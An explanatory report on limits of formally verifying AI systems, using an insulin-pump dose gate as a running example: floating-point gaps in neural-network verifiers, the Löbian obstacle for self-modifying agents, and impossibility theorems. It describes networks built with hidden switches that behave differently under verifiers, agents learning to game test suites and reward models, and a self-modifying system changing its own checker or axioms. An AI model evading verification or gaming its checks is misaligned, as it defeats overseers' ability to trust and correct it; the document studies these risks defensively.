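Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the network that runs on a chip rounds after every operation. A property can therefore hold for the exact function and fail for the one the chip computes.

The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last binary digit. A chip that computes (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 therefore gets 0, but if it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Both orders give 1 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that reasons about real numbers cannot distinguish them. Graphics processors and ordinary processors often add the same numbers in different orders.

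These errors are usually tiny and matter only when an output is very close to the limit, but an attacker can search for inputs where that happens. In 2020, Jia and Rinard found such inputs, which violated robustness results from a verifier that was supposed to be exact. An attacker who designs the network can also use a calculation like the one above as a hidden switch. In 2025, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

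The same problem has come up in the contest. In earlier years, an input counted as a violation even if it missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original property and the other about the relaxed one. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation still gets its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that claimed to have proved the property.

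Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because the organizers' own reference calculation also uses floating-point numbers. Some verifiers take rounding into account. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors.

A developer can allow for rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than the patient needs. For a dose network with moderate weights, a margin of 0.01 units would probably be ample. If someone else supplied the network, the developer would also have to calculate how large the rounding errors can get on the actual chip, because a hostile designer can make them large enough to exceed the margin. A gate that counts whole steps after the network has produced its output makes this calculation unnecessary.

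### Large language models

Neither contest included a language model that writes text. The closest problem, safeNLP, uses a language model, but the proof does not cover it.

safeNLP deals with two kinds of message to a chatbot: questions about whether it is a robot, and medical questions. An existing language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list. To specify what the small network should do, the researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them all into numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier has to show that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

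A successful proof covers about 4,000 parameters but not the language model that turns sentences into numbers. If a patient words a question in a way the researchers did not generate, the language model may place it outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence with a different meaning.

Large language models have billions of parameters or more, making them far larger than the transformers in these contests. Even a verifier that could handle them would need a specification. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful medical advice from good advice across all of them. Robustness to small numerical changes is easier to specify but less useful, because replacing one word with another is not a small numerical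 change, and a single "not" can reverse the right answer.

Nobody can currently prove that the language model that proposes insulin doses reads the glucose history correctly, that rewording the prompt leaves the dose unchanged, or that the model's explanation matches the reason for the dose. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that small verified networks could screen the messages that reach a larger model. The proof would cover the screening network's decisions within the chosen boxes, but the larger model would remain unverified.

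## Can a self-modifying AI system rely on proofs without proving its own logic sound?

A developer who trusts T can accept a proof in T that the insulin gate keeps to its limit, without a proof in T that T is trustworthy. The developer's trust is no longer enough if the system relying on proofs also builds its own replacement. Suppose an AI system may rewrite its own software only when it has a proof in T that the new version is safe. If the new version will follow the same rule, the old version has to use T alone to assess a system that acts on proofs in T. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof in T that T is consistent. Löb's theorem goes further and rules out what the old version needs, which is a general proof in T that any safety claim proved in T is true.

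### Löb's theorem

Anyone who believes that T is sound accepts every sentence of the form "if T proves P, then P". But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T itself proves "if T proves P, then P" only when it already proves P.

The result follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few lines.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Let T′ be T with "not P" as an extra axiom. By step 1, T′ proves that T does not prove P.
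3. If T′ contained a contradiction, T would prove P, because that is how proof by contradiction works. T′ can establish this elementary fact, so with step 2 it proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent.
5. So T proves P.

If P is the statement 0 = 1, then "if T proves P, then P" amounts to Con(T), and Löb's theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. Such a sentence H is equivalent to the claim that T proves H, whereas Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove G. It was not obvious whether H is true. But T proves "if T proves H, then H", so by Löb's theorem T proves H, and H is therefore true.

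### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its key properties, as one tile repeats the pattern of the last.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple version of such an agent. An unproved component, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action; otherwise it takes the default. This resembles the insulin gate, except that the suggester has to supply a proof. The possible actions include replacing the agent's own code and leaving it unchanged.

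Suppose the pump's control software works this way, and let Safe(Q) mean that program Q keeps the four-hour total at or below L. The current version is evaluating a successor that installs any program Q for which it finds a proof in T of Safe(Q). The current version can read the successor's code and prove that every program the successor installs has such a proof. To conclude that those programs are safe, it also needs the statement that, for every Q, if T proves Safe(Q), then Safe(Q) is true.

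By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only if it proves Safe(Q) for every program Q. One such program delivers 11 units as soon as it starts, and T can prove by a short calculation that this program is unsafe. T would therefore be inconsistent if it proved the statement. So if T is consistent, the current version cannot justify its successor in this way, even if the successor is an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

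The designers of the first version believed that T's theorems are true, so they concluded that an agent acting only on proofs in T would be safe. The agent cannot repeat this argument, because it cannot prove in T that T's theorems are true.

The Gödel machine, an older design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, runs into the same obstacle. It rewrites itself whenever it can prove that rewriting is better than carrying on as before. Fallenstein and Soares point out a second difficulty. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that the theory contains a contradiction. If it stayed unchanged, it could still rewrite itself later, and it might use such a contradiction to "prove" that it should adopt what happens to be the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

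### Ever weaker theories

The simplest repair is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be ZFC plus the axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ will act only on true theorems, so it can build that successor. The successor can then build one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite this way.

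This may be adequate for a pump. With one upgrade a month for four years, the first version could start at T₄₈. Fallenstein and Soares note that a single inaccessible cardinal is enough to guarantee that every theory in the series is consistent, and Lean's logic already assumes infinitely many. It is harder when the number of rewrites isn't known in advance. An agent could start with a theory that contains every Tₙ and choose any n at the first rewrite, but after that n can only decrease, as in the descending sequences used in Gentzen's proof.

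Fallenstein found a better series, which never ends. Each theory is sound and can prove that any theorem of the next one is true if it states that a checkable condition holds for every whole number. The dose limit has this form, as does Fallenstein and Soares's example, "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", for every ℓ. An agent that only needs guarantees of this form can justify rewrites indefinitely.

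The form is less restrictive than it looks, because it can express some comparisons between infinite sums. Suppose an agent wants to show that a new plan earns at least as much total reward as the default. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the rewards are weighted so that later steps count for less and the total is finite. No finite calculation settles this directly, but the claim is equivalent to a list of finite comparisons. For every pair of cutoff times, the new plan's reward up to the first cutoff, plus the most that could come afterwards, must be at least the default's reward up to the second. A computer can check each comparison if the rewards, the weights and the sum of all the weights are computable fractions.

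This approach requires someone outside the system to believe that the theories in the series are sound, and it does not cover claims that something eventually happens.

Such schemes are also hard to implement in software. One requires a proof that an action is safe for some number of further steps, without telling the proof system the number. Ramana Kumar, who later published the bogus Collatz proof, and his team tried to implement it in a higher-order-logic proof assistant, for toy agents in a simulated world called Botworld. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports that the team built much of the groundwork and learned what a prototype would require, but that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking.

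### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use a small example to show what can go wrong if the agent instead trusts its successor's reasoning outright. In the example, an agent has to make sure that someone presses a button, and it does not matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it waits. At the next step the situation is identical, so it waits again, and nobody ever presses the button.

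In the proof-based version, the agent's trust in its own proofs makes its theory inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. But the informal argument doesn't involve a proof system, only enough trust in what the later agent will conclude. Almost the same paradox arose in a system by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others that used probabilities instead of proofs in the hope of avoiding the Löbian obstacle.

If the agent uses ordinary ZFC, it cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle is how ZFC solves the paradox, and that anyone who removes the obstacle has to take care not to bring back the paradox.

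Pressing the button eventually is a liveness property, and a deadline removes the difficulty, as it did for the pump's doses. Suppose the controller must deliver a permitted dose within five minutes. In the fifth minute it has no later version to rely on, so it has to deliver. In the fourth minute it may wait, because it can work out from the code that it will deliver in the fifth. Each decision to wait relies on a later step, and the deadline ends this chain, which would otherwise go on forever.

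### Acting on what is assertible

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a case that involves no self-modification. A machine is allowed to take some action once it has established a statement A. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same theory T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can then conclude that T proves A, but by Löb's theorem it cannot infer A from this. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

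One could let the machine act on "T proves A" as well as on A, but this requires T to be more than consistent. For example, ZFC*, which is ZFC plus the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, proves that every statement has a proof in ZFC*, so a machine that acted on such theorems would install anything. Acting on a checked proof of the dose limit requires only that T be consistent, but acting on a theorem of T that such a proof exists requires T to be Σ1-sound, since "a proof exists" is a claim that a search halts.

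Weaver gives two further cases that this permission does not cover. T may prove "A, or T proves A" without proving either half. Or T may prove that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof, without proving that A(n) holds for every n. A reader who trusts T would conclude A in the first case and that A(n) holds for every n in the second, but the machine cannot.

Weaver's remedy introduces the notion of an assertible statement, meaning one that has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's axioms allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The reverse inference would be circular, because it would declare every justification valid, including any that relied on that inference. Adding these axioms to a sound theory of arithmetic produces a larger system that proves, in a single sentence, that all of its own theorems are assertible, and also proves that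 its own consistency is assertible. Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, because the system still does not prove that it is consistent.

An engineer could then let the pump's controller install any program that it proves assertibly safe. The controller now has the general statement it lacked, that whatever its successor proves is assertible. Weaver also proved that if the original theory is sound, the larger system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, or to be assertibly assertible, and so on for any number of layers. To rely on that result, the engineer has to assume that the original theory is sound. The controller still can't prove in general that assertible statements are true, so it acts on proofs of assertible safety because the engineer gave it a rule to do so. The system also can't use the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") for statements about assertibility,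 because it could then prove a contradiction assertible.

### Probabilistic trust

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method of reasoning without certainty. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. The probabilities act as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

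Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability such an algorithm assigns on day n to T having no contradiction shorter than f(n) approaches 1 as n increases. They also proved a form of self-trust. Roughly, the algorithm's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above 90%, is at least about 90%.

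Such trust comes close to what a self-modifying agent needs, and Kumar told Creighton that logical inductors might solve the problem. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, with no indication of when the probabilities become accurate enough to use, and the known algorithms are far too slow to run in practice. The probability of Con(T), which covers proofs of any length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. An approximate guarantee that takes effect after an unknown time is not usable for a medical device that must exceed its limit less than once in a billion hours.

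Trusting its later probabilities is not enough for an agent, because it also has to choose well. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but add that he did not show that such agents tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. A positive result matters more than the absence of the obstacle, because an earlier probabilistic system was subject to the procrastination paradox.

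### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists often describe ideal reasoners with logics of knowledge and belief, and these logics usually contain the self-trust that Löb's theorem punishes. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions that together yield the theorem for any notion of knowledge:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to its own knowledge of them.
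- If it knows "if A, then B" and knows A, it knows B.
- It knows everything the logic proves.
- If it knows A, it knows that it knows A. (Logicians call this positive introspection.)

The standard logic of knowledge, S5, meets the last three and also has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If self-referential sentences are allowed, Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The usual logic of belief fails in a similar way, because its axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction can be used to derive that the agent does believe one.

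Ahrenbach presents two alternative logics that avoid the problem, and argues that at least one of the standard assumptions must be dropped. Dropping the assumption that whatever is known is true would need a philosophical defense that Ahrenbach does not offer, and banning self-reference would make the logic unsuitable for humanlike agents. The natural candidate is therefore positive introspection, though an agent may then know something without knowing that it knows it.

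A Löb-safe logic may suit a person better than the standard logic does, but it is little help to a system whose knowledge consists of proofs in T. If T proves A, then T also proves that A is provable in T. This is one of the three facts about provability behind Gödel's theorem, and a designer cannot remove it. A Löb-safe logic therefore describes a different kind of reasoner, and it would still be necessary to explain how that reasoner reaches conclusions reliable enough to act on.

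### Checking each successor

The obstacle arises only when a system needs a general statement about everything T proves. A developer can avoid needing one by keeping a proof checker outside the part that changes. The AI system may propose any new version of itself, but it has to supply a proof in T that this particular version is safe. The checker installs the new version if the proof is valid and otherwise keeps the old one. Any replacement that the new version later proposes goes through the same checker.

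The developer assumes once, for all upgrades, that T is consistent, and no part of this arrangement has to prove it. If T is consistent, every version that passes the check keeps to the dose limit, because a consistent theory proves no false statement of this kind. The check is the same line-by-line work that is tedious for Weaver's machine, but a computer can usually do it easily.

An upgrade of the insulin gate shows what such a proof has to contain. The old gate counts doses in steps of 0.05 units, so its limit is 200 steps. Every minute, it adds up its whole four-hour list. To save battery, an AI model proposes a new gate that keeps a running total, subtracting the entry that has just expired and adding any new dose each minute.

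Suppose the pump switches to the new gate at 2:00 p.m., after doses of 4 units at noon and 3 at 1:30. If the new gate starts with an empty list and a total of zero, it will allow another 10 units straight away, and the patient will have received 17 in two hours. A proof that assumed a freshly started pump would miss this. The checker should therefore demand a proof of three things:

1. At the moment of the switch, the new gate's list matches the old one and its running total equals the sum of the entries, here 140 steps.
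2. Every minute's update keeps the running total equal to that sum.
3. The gate permits a dose only if the new total is at most 200 steps.

The proof follows the same pattern as the original one. It is about the new gate's code and does not address whether T is sound. If the AI model cannot produce a proof, the patient keeps the old gate, which is safe but uses more battery.

The developer could also keep the gate fixed and let the AI model rewrite only the part that proposes doses. Upgrades would then need no proof, because the gate checks every dose regardless of how the model produced it.

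### Where this approach reaches its limits

Every proposed version needs its own proof. The proof for a program that keeps a running total takes a page, while the proof for a new operating system might take years of work, although AI systems now write long proofs much faster than people do. A few proofs are too long to write out at all. Weaver mentions statements for which a short argument shows that a proof exists, but the proof itself is astronomically long. If an upgrade's safety depends on such a statement, a checker that requires the full proof will reject it, even though anyone who trusts T can see that the upgrade is safe. The checker will reject some other safe upgrades too because, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves, no gate that always gives an answer can accept exactly the updates that are improvements.

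Many upgrades of the checker itself also avoid the obstacle. Suppose the AI model proposes a faster checker for the same theory T. Before the switch, the old checker can verify a proof that the new one accepts only valid proofs in T. As with Candle, Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof. The claim also has the same form as the dose limit, because a computer can test it on any given file. So if T is consistent and proves the claim, the new checker accepts only valid proofs. The same holds for each later checker, so the assumption that T is consistent covers the whole chain, provided the first checker works.

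If a new checker uses a weaker theory than the old checker's theory T, the old checker can require a proof that every theorem of the new theory is also a theorem of T. If the new theory is stronger, as when Lean's logic replaces higher-order logic, T cannot prove it consistent, so a person has to decide whether to trust it, on the kind of evidence that exists for set theory. A system that could make this change without human approval could adopt an inconsistent theory and then prove anything safe. It would be sensible to require a human signature for any change of axioms, which should be rare.

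The hardest case is a successor whose behavior nobody can foresee. A proof about a fixed program works through its code, but a successor might learn for a year, design new hardware and write programs by methods that neither the developer nor the current system understands. The current system cannot work through code that does not exist yet. To approve the successor once and then let it run without a checker, the current system has to show that the successor will reason correctly, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that argument.

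Keeping the checker in place helps only if someone can state the conditions each action must satisfy. This is easy for the pump, because the gate adds up doses. It is much harder to say which emails an AI agent may send or which chip designs are harmless. A proof about the effects of an email also requires a model of the people who read it. Even with the checker in place, a successor can do damage if it can affect the world by a route the checker does not guard.

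### Does the obstacle matter for systems that do not prove theorems?

Today's AI systems mostly change without proving anything. Training adjusts billions of numbers to improve a score. In the agent systems that Moser and colleagues describe, an AI model proposes a change to its own code, prompt or weights, and a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer accepts or rejects it. These verdicts are not presented as theorems, so Löb's theorem does not stop the checks from approving a successor. The checks fail for other reasons, above all when the model learns to produce what they reward instead of what they were meant to measure.

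Skeptics have argued since 2013 that the obstacle is a quirk of one artificial design. People change their minds and their methods, and trust colleagues who do the same, without first proving that human reasoning is sound. Engineers who verify software also avoid the obstacle, because they prove facts about the loops and variables in a particular program. A self-modifying system could choose successors that are easy to analyze the same way. This would rule out some good designs but might leave plenty of others.

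Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent which reasons about its environment in formal logic is unrealistic. They defend the model by arguing that source code, unlike the physical world, is a natural subject for formal proof, and that a system that needed very high confidence in a rewrite of its code would probably use a proof. They also expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs, and their main evidence is the procrastination paradox in probabilistic logic. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) groups the difficulty with other problems faced by an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent must reason about a world that includes itself, using a model small enough to fit inside the agent.

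People do not make billions of changes to their own minds in a row, which weakens the argument from human reasoning. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, a billion independent changes would corrupt them about a thousand times on average. Ordinary judgment is far too unreliable for that many changes, and proof is the best known way to achieve the reliability needed. But a system can rely on proofs checked by a fixed checker without proving its own logic sound. The need for reliability therefore supports work on the Löbian obstacle only if successors become too strange to verify one at a time and must run without a checker that a person controls.

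On present evidence, the skeptics are right that the obstacle doesn't matter in practice for verified devices, and they are probably right about most near-term AI systems. Nobody needs to solve it to upgrade an insulin gate, and the unverified gates in current agent systems have more urgent faults. The case for taking it seriously is about a system that would redesign itself many times with nobody able to approve each step. No fully satisfactory solution is known for such a system, so its developer has a good reason to prevent it from modifying the checker and its axioms.

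## Do impossibility theorems rule out verifying advanced AI?

Several recent papers argue that nobody will ever be able to verify the most capable AI systems in any logic. Most of these arguments are based on Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer about every program, but an engineer may still be able to prove that one particular program is safe.

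### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as "returns 0 on every input", rather than properties of its text, such as "contains no loop". A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of behavior, no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program has it and always finish with the correct answer.

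The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

The same reasoning applies to the dose limit. Suppose a tool could decide, for every possible insulin gate, whether it ever lets through more than L units in four hours. For any program P, we could build a gate that works normally while running P in the background, one step per tick, and delivers L + 1 units at once if P ever stops. This gate is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the tool would solve the halting problem.

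Impossibility theorems do not make the ordinary insulin gate unverifiable, since its proof takes a paragraph. For any single program, either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers a given yes-or-no question about it, though it can be hard to know which.

The argument does show that any consistent theory T that a proof checker can use will fail to prove the safety of some safe gates. If T could prove the safety of every safe gate, one could test any gate on every history in turn while also searching through every proof in T. The tests would eventually expose an unsafe gate, and the search would eventually find a proof for a safe one. This procedure would decide safety for every gate, which is impossible.

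For example, T cannot prove the safety of a gate that searches in the background for a contradiction in T and delivers 11 units if it finds one. The gate is safe if T is consistent, but its safety is equivalent to Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove.

### What engineers can still do

A verifier can avoid Rice's theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". For example, it can search for a proof for an hour and then give up. Such a verifier always finishes and never has to give a wrong answer, but it will reject some safe programs.

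An engineer can also restrict the class of programs. A gate with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so in principle an algorithm can check them all. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to the neural networks in the verification competitions, because each does a fixed number of operations for every output.

The most useful option is to write the program and its proof together. The engineer then only has to verify a program chosen because there is a short argument that it is safe, rather than an arbitrary program. If the proof fails, the engineer changes the program.

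*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can check every AI system, always finish, and always determine correctly whether the system will keep to its authorized goal forever. The proof uses a system that simulates some program and switches goals if the program stops. Combining several verifiers does not help, because together they are still one algorithm.

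They add that the theorem does not cover verifiers that abstain, restricted classes of systems, or controllers that change what the system does later. It also does not apply to guarantees over a fixed period, since one can simulate the system to the end of that period. Simulation is less useful for the pump. Their theorem assumes a fixed environment, so there is only one run to simulate, but the gate faces far too many possible histories to simulate them all, so a four-year guarantee for it still needs a proof.

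Li and colleagues conclude that oversight has to include checks during operation. The theorem is a weak reason for this, because it does not apply to an individually verified system. Their better reason is that a system's own records may lack the necessary information. For example, a coding agent might update a service through an alias. If the alias points to the wrong service, the agent's log may look the same. An insulin pump's log likewise cannot show that the patient also injected insulin by hand, so somebody has to ask the patient.

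### A verifier that has to judge itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that a safe and trusted AI system cannot be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). This sounds alarming, but "safe" meant only that the system never makes a false claim. A system that gave accurate instructions for making a poison would have counted as safe. In the version for the FORC 2026 conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, they replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The definitions are:

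- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is right. It may also answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

No system can meet all three. Their main proof is about whether programs stop, but they extend it to whether programs enter harmful states, which covers the dose limit. Let A be a verifier that always finishes. Suppose a gate contains a copy of A and runs it on the gate's own code. The gate delivers 11 units if A answers "safe" and never delivers anything otherwise.

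1. If A answered "safe", the gate would break the limit, so the answer would be false.
2. An accurate A therefore does not answer "safe". The gate then delivers nothing, so it is safe.
3. "Unsafe" would also be false, so A has to answer "don't know".
4. An engineer who trusts A can follow steps 1 and 2 and conclude that the gate is safe.

The engineer has solved a problem that A cannot solve, but only by assuming that A is accurate. A could follow the same steps and prove "if A is accurate, this gate is safe". But A lacks that assumption, and Löb's theorem shows why a system that works by proof cannot simply supply it.

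The same construction works against people. A gate could be built to deliver 11 units if the engineer says it is safe. A colleague who trusts the engineer can see that this gate is safe, but the engineer cannot truthfully say so. By this standard, an accurate and trusted engineer doesn't have human-level reasoning either. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior overall, but under their definition one such puzzle is enough for a system to fail.

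The problem remains even with a better verifier. A new version of A could recognize the old puzzle, but one can build another puzzle around the new version. The problem also remains if the verifier gives probabilities. Suppose a verifier always finishes, and its probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth whenever it answers. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that some program stops with probability at least 0.99, yet this verifier always abstains on it.

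They acknowledge that a verifier could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they suggest that programs that call their own verifier may become plausible once AI systems are general-purpose. That is fair, but an engineer loses little by rejecting such programs, because the gate in the example never delivers any insulin.

### Finite machines

Real computers are finite, so questions about their programs are decidable, but checking the answers can still take a long time. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that for any time limit there is a program that does not stop within it, and people who trust the AI system A can prove this in a few lines. If A is accurate, it has to answer "don't know" about this program unless it runs for almost as long as the time limit.

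*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues more broadly that no verifier for AGI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible verifier never gives a wrong answer, a complete one settles every case, and a tractable one runs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Exhaustive search can always check one fixed finite system, but the hardest cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most experts believe that no fast method solves all such problems. The obstacle to checking all finite systems at once is a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there exists",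 is true in every finite structure.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that settles every statement about all finite structures, but it allows proofs of individual statements, including one about the insulin gate. The gate's four-hour memory has about 10⁵⁵³ possible contents, too many for any computer to check one by one, but the proof by induction is short. The same proof works for a memory of any length, so it covers infinitely many finite gates.

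An engineer can therefore give up completeness and keep the verifier fast and infallible. A manufacturer needs only one good gate, so the verifier can return "don't know" for most other programs.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes can examine only a finite part of a system's behavior, so a system could behave well there and badly everywhere else. This is a serious warning for developers who rely on test suites, since a pump could stay within its limit for the first million tests and exceed it afterwards. The result does not apply to proofs, because a proof checker checks an argument about the code, which is finite, rather than sampling behavior, and induction extends that argument to every history.

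### Systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. For a broad class of rules and properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its next version both have the property or both lack it. The proof treats this agreement between versions as a property of the original program and applies Rice's theorem to it.

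The theorem assumes that a program that outputs nothing lacks the property. This assumption suits a liveness property but fails for a dose limit, which an insulin pump respects if it never delivers insulin. The gap is easy to repair because the proof needs only a rule that changes the property's status for some programs but not others.

A larger problem is the conclusion that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. Gumbau Mezquita claims that even if a program is known to have the property, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will. The paper's own example contradicts this. In the example, the property is that a program gives an output for every input, and the rule for producing the next version keeps the program's answer to input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. Every program with the property loses it at the next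 step, so for these programs an algorithm can decide correctly by always answering no.

For some other rules, the question is undecidable. For example, the next version might run an arbitrary program in the background and break the dose limit if that program stops. But the developer can choose the rule. If a fixed checker requires a safety proof for each new version, the system can keep changing indefinitely and stay within the limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rule avoids the theorem, though it also prevents some self-improvement.

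Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor for an advanced AI system would have to be an AGI itself, and would then need its own supervisor, and so on forever. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can be a small, fixed program even when the system that writes the proof is far more capable. However, that system has to find a proof, and the checker blocks safe actions that come without one or whose proofs are too long.

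### Complicated cases

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) looks for a limit on verification in the complexity of individual cases. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

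Hasan encodes an AI system's input, output and the policy it must follow as a single string x. Hasan proves that for any sound theory T and every large enough n, T never proves a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

To see why, let n be a billion bits and suppose T proved such a statement. A program could search through T's proofs until it found a proof of one, and then print x. The program would need only the search routine and the number n, which takes about 30 bits to write, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. This contradicts the statement that no program that short can print x. Gregory Chaitin used this argument in 1974, without the policy.

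Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given level of complexity. This doesn't follow, because T may prove that x complies without proving anything about its complexity. For example, a four-year record of randomly chosen doses is very complex, but a computer can add the doses in each four-hour window and compare the totals with L. Any theory with basic arithmetic proves every correct result of this kind.

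T does miss compliant cases for some policies, such as "start only programs that will run forever", which might suit an agent that launches monitoring software. If T could prove every true statement that a program runs forever, one could decide the halting problem by searching T's proofs while running the program. This explanation does not involve complexity.

The proposed remedy is to have the AI system attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But it would not get around the claimed limit, because if T could not prove that an output complies, there would be no proof in T to attach.

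### Does every safe system have a safety proof?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) draw nearly the opposite lesson from logic. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which predates his incompleteness theorems and implies that any statement true in all models has a proof. Since even the largest computers have finitely many states, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, there "*must*" be a way to violate it. A powerful and malicious AI system might find that way, so they conclude that humanity needs infrastructure with safety proofs.

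The completeness theorem concerns statements that are true in every model of some axioms, whereas a safety property has to be true only of the actual machine. The axioms of arithmetic also have unintended models, in which a true statement about ordinary numbers can be false.

The searching gate is a counterexample. Suppose it searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and ZFC is consistent. Then the gate never breaks its limit, but ZFC cannot prove this. By the completeness theorem, ZFC has a model in which the gate does break the limit. In that model, the search succeeds at a tick whose number is greater than every ordinary whole number. No real clock reaches that tick, so an attacker cannot exploit the violation.

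The step about finitely many states partly answers this objection, since a real searching gate would eventually run out of memory. Given a complete description of a finite machine and all its possible inputs, either some run violates the safety property or the full list of cases proves that none does. This weaker claim follows from exhaustive checking, without the completeness theorem. Completeness fails when only finite models count, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no proof system can prove exactly the statements true in all finite structures.

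The weaker claim also guarantees much less. The full list of cases may be far too long to write down, and there may be no shorter proof. For example, the claim that no attack below a certain size and running time can forge a digital signature with a fixed key length covers finitely many cases. Nobody has a usable proof of it for the signature schemes in everyday use, whose security rests on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. The lack of a proof does not give anyone a practical attack, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves propose checking cryptographic signatures before a machine may act.

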